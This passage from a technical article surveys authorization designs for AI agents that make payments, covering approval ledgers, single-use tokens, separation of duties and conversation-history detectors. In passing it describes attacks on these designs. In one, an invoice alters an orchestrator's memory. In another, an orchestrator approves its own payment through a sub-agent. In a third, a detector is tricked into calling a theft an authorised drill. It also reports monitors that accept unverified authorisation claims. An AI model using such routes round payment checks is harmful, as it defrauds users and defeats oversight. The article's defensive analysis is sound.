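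| Separation of duties | Who prepared the payment | The same agent prepares and approves it |
| Revocation | Whether the user has withdrawn permission | The old permission works until it expires |

Revocation is the easiest to reconcile with a stateless check, because the current policy it consults can include a list of withdrawn permissions.

Separation of duties means that no one person may control a whole sensitive process. A check without memory might still enforce this rule for payments if each request includes a statement signed by whoever prepared the payment. But if an orchestrator tells one sub-agent to prepare a payment and another to approve it, the payment passes the check even though the orchestrator made both decisions. The approval has to come from a person or system that the orchestrator doesn't direct.

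*AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng et al., 2026) presents a ledger that covers several of these rules. Each permission can have a limit per call, a total limit, a number of uses and an expiry time. If the software can't determine the amount of a payment, a permission with a spending limit doesn't cover it. AGATE deducts the amount when it allows the call, before the tool runs. This is cautious, but a payment that fails at the bank would still count against the budget unless somebody corrected the ledger.

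### Two tokens from one approval

Single-use tokens can fail to prevent repeated payments even without an attacker. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who approves one transfer of $500. The agent receives a token and uses it to make the transfer, but the bank's confirmation gets lost. The agent cannot tell whether the transfer succeeded, so it requests another token. If the issuer records only that the first token has been used, it may create a second one for the same approval, and another $500 leaves the account.

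To see how often agents ask again, the researchers gave three families of models 282 high-risk actions with uncertain outcomes. Over 10,152 runs, the agents proposed an equivalent action again in 39.8% of cases:

| What went wrong | Runs with a repeated proposal |
|---|---|
| The confirmation was lost | 58% |
| The request timed out | 46% |
| The result was ambiguous | 31% |
| Another agent took over, or the agent restarted | 24% |

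A system that tracked only tokens issued a new one in all 4,036 of these cases. Xu and colleagues instead track the approval itself, which they write as

α = (σ, e, b)

where σ is the exact action, e is the event in which the user confirmed it, and b is the number of times it may happen. Their system, CapLease, allows only one record for each pair of σ and e. A second request finds the existing record and gets no new permission. If the user really wants to make the same payment twice, she has to confirm it again, which creates a new e.

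Each permitted use goes through three stages:

1. **Issued.** The ledger records the approval.
2. **Prepared.** The ledger reserves the use for one attempt and gives that attempt a fixed identifier. If several sub-agents try at the same time, only one can succeed.
3. **Committed.** The payment service returns a receipt with the same identifier, and the ledger marks the use as complete.

If the agent crashes after the second stage, it retries with the same identifier, so the payment service can return the earlier result, as in Continuity. Withdrawals of permission go through the same ledger. A withdrawal stops the payment only if it comes before preparation; otherwise the payment continues.

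The rule also applies when an agent passes its permission to a sub-agent. The ledger deducts the sub-agent's uses from the agent's own, so the two can't both use the same approval.

CapLease prevented every duplicate in these tests, but so did an ordinary server that kept the same records without giving the agent a signed token describing its permission. Xu and colleagues conclude that the protection comes from the lasting record, not the form of the token.

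The guarantee can fail if the payment service ignores the identifier, because a crash between the payment and the receipt can then cause a second payment. The ledger also has to recognise when two differently written requests mean the same thing, such as "400" and "400.00". It missed 0.9% of equivalent pairs with rules written for each tool, and 13.9% without them. And it relies on other software to decide which actions need permission. When the researchers mislabelled actions that change something as read-only, 97% of 9,584 security test cases had an unsafe result.

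### Conversation memory and protected records

A spending limit needs a record of past payments. This doesn't contradict the earlier point in the invoice example that authority shouldn't depend on what the orchestrator remembers, because the two kinds of memory differ in who can change them and what they may be used for.

A supplier's invoice or a careless summary can alter the orchestrator's memory of the conversation. In a protected record, by contrast, the payment service enters each payment it makes, and trusted software enters each approval the user confirms. The orchestrator can check the remaining budget but can't change it by writing a persuasive message. Similarly, in AGATE, nothing in a task, a document or a remembered conversation can create a permission.

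Keeping a record outside the conversation isn't enough if the record contains too little. For example, some of the saved rules in *When Consent Outlives Context* contained only a tool's name. Ordinary logs can also contain too little. *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (Mishra and Sharad, 2026) points out that the same audit log can fit several incompatible accounts of who delegated what. The record therefore needs to link each payment to a particular approval and include that approval's payee, amount and number of uses.

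It should also store these facts in separate fields that software can check. The paper *silence is endorsement* describes handoffs that keep the claim that an action is authorised but lose the warning that this claim is unverified. Telling a monitoring model to reject unverified claims didn't work reliably, because some models still accepted them and others rejected legitimate requests.

A detector that reads the conversation history can still provide a useful warning, because it might flag several harmless requests that add up to a theft, which a ledger of payments would miss. But the detector should only be able to block an action or ask the user about it, never approve it. Then, if an attacker tricks the detector into classifying the whole sequence as an authorised drill, the payment still needs a valid approval from the ledger.

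Under this arrangement, an attacker who can't steal the remaining budget may be able to waste it on pointless but permitted payments, leaving the user unable to pay a real bill. Separate limits for each task or supplier would reduce the damage.

### Privacy, cost and false alarms

A payment ledger can protect privacy fairly well because it needs few details. A monthly limit requires only a running total, and a single-use approval needs an entry only until it expires, because the service refuses expired approvals anyway. Storing fingerprints instead of names offers less protection than it might appear, because someone who knows the likely suppliers and amounts can calculate their fingerprints and compare them with the stored ones.

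Detecting attacks that involve several kinds of action requires much more information. The full-log detector reads everything users write. The filtered memory keeps fewer messages, but it stores their original text and selects the ones that fit the agent's role least well. If a customer mentions an illness while asking customer support about a late order, the filtered memory might keep that message. A company could delete messages sooner, but then a patient attacker could wait until the messages from earlier steps were gone.

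The costs differ greatly too. CapLease's three stages took an average of 0.92 milliseconds, and the ledger handled 4,650 operations a second with eight workers. The full-log detector read about 51,000 tokens per scenario, and that was for a single check at the end, when an attack might already have succeeded. Checking after every message would mean reading the early messages repeatedly. For 25 messages of equal length, that comes to

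1 + 2 + … + 25 = 325 messages

or 13 times as much reading. Model providers can reuse their work on text that hasn't changed, which would remove much of this cost because the log only grows at the end. It would help the filtered memory less, because new messages change its order. On average, only 44% of it stayed in place from one check to the next.

A ledger can also refuse legitimate work. If the user receives six genuine invoices for 90 in one month, the sixth payment will exceed the limit of 500. The service can explain why and ask her to raise the limit, so the interruption is at least predictable. The agent may need an explanation as well. In tests on 100 tasks under attack, agents that received only a refusal completed nine tasks safely. The number rose to 37 when they received structured feedback, and to 55 when they used the stated reason to make a new plan.

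Rules about where data came from seem to cause more trouble. AGATE compares text in outgoing requests with text from protected sources, and it refused something in six of 11 harmless file-processing scenarios. It also missed a request containing a rewritten version of the protected text, so refusing fewer matches would reduce false alarms but let more leaks through.

The language-model detectors are the least suitable for refusing actions automatically. Even the best flagged three of the 14 harmless scenarios that resembled attacks, and a long series of similar approvals is normal in an accounts department at the end of the month. An alarm could make the payment service require a new confirmation of the next payment, so that a false alarm would delay a legitimate payment but not block it.
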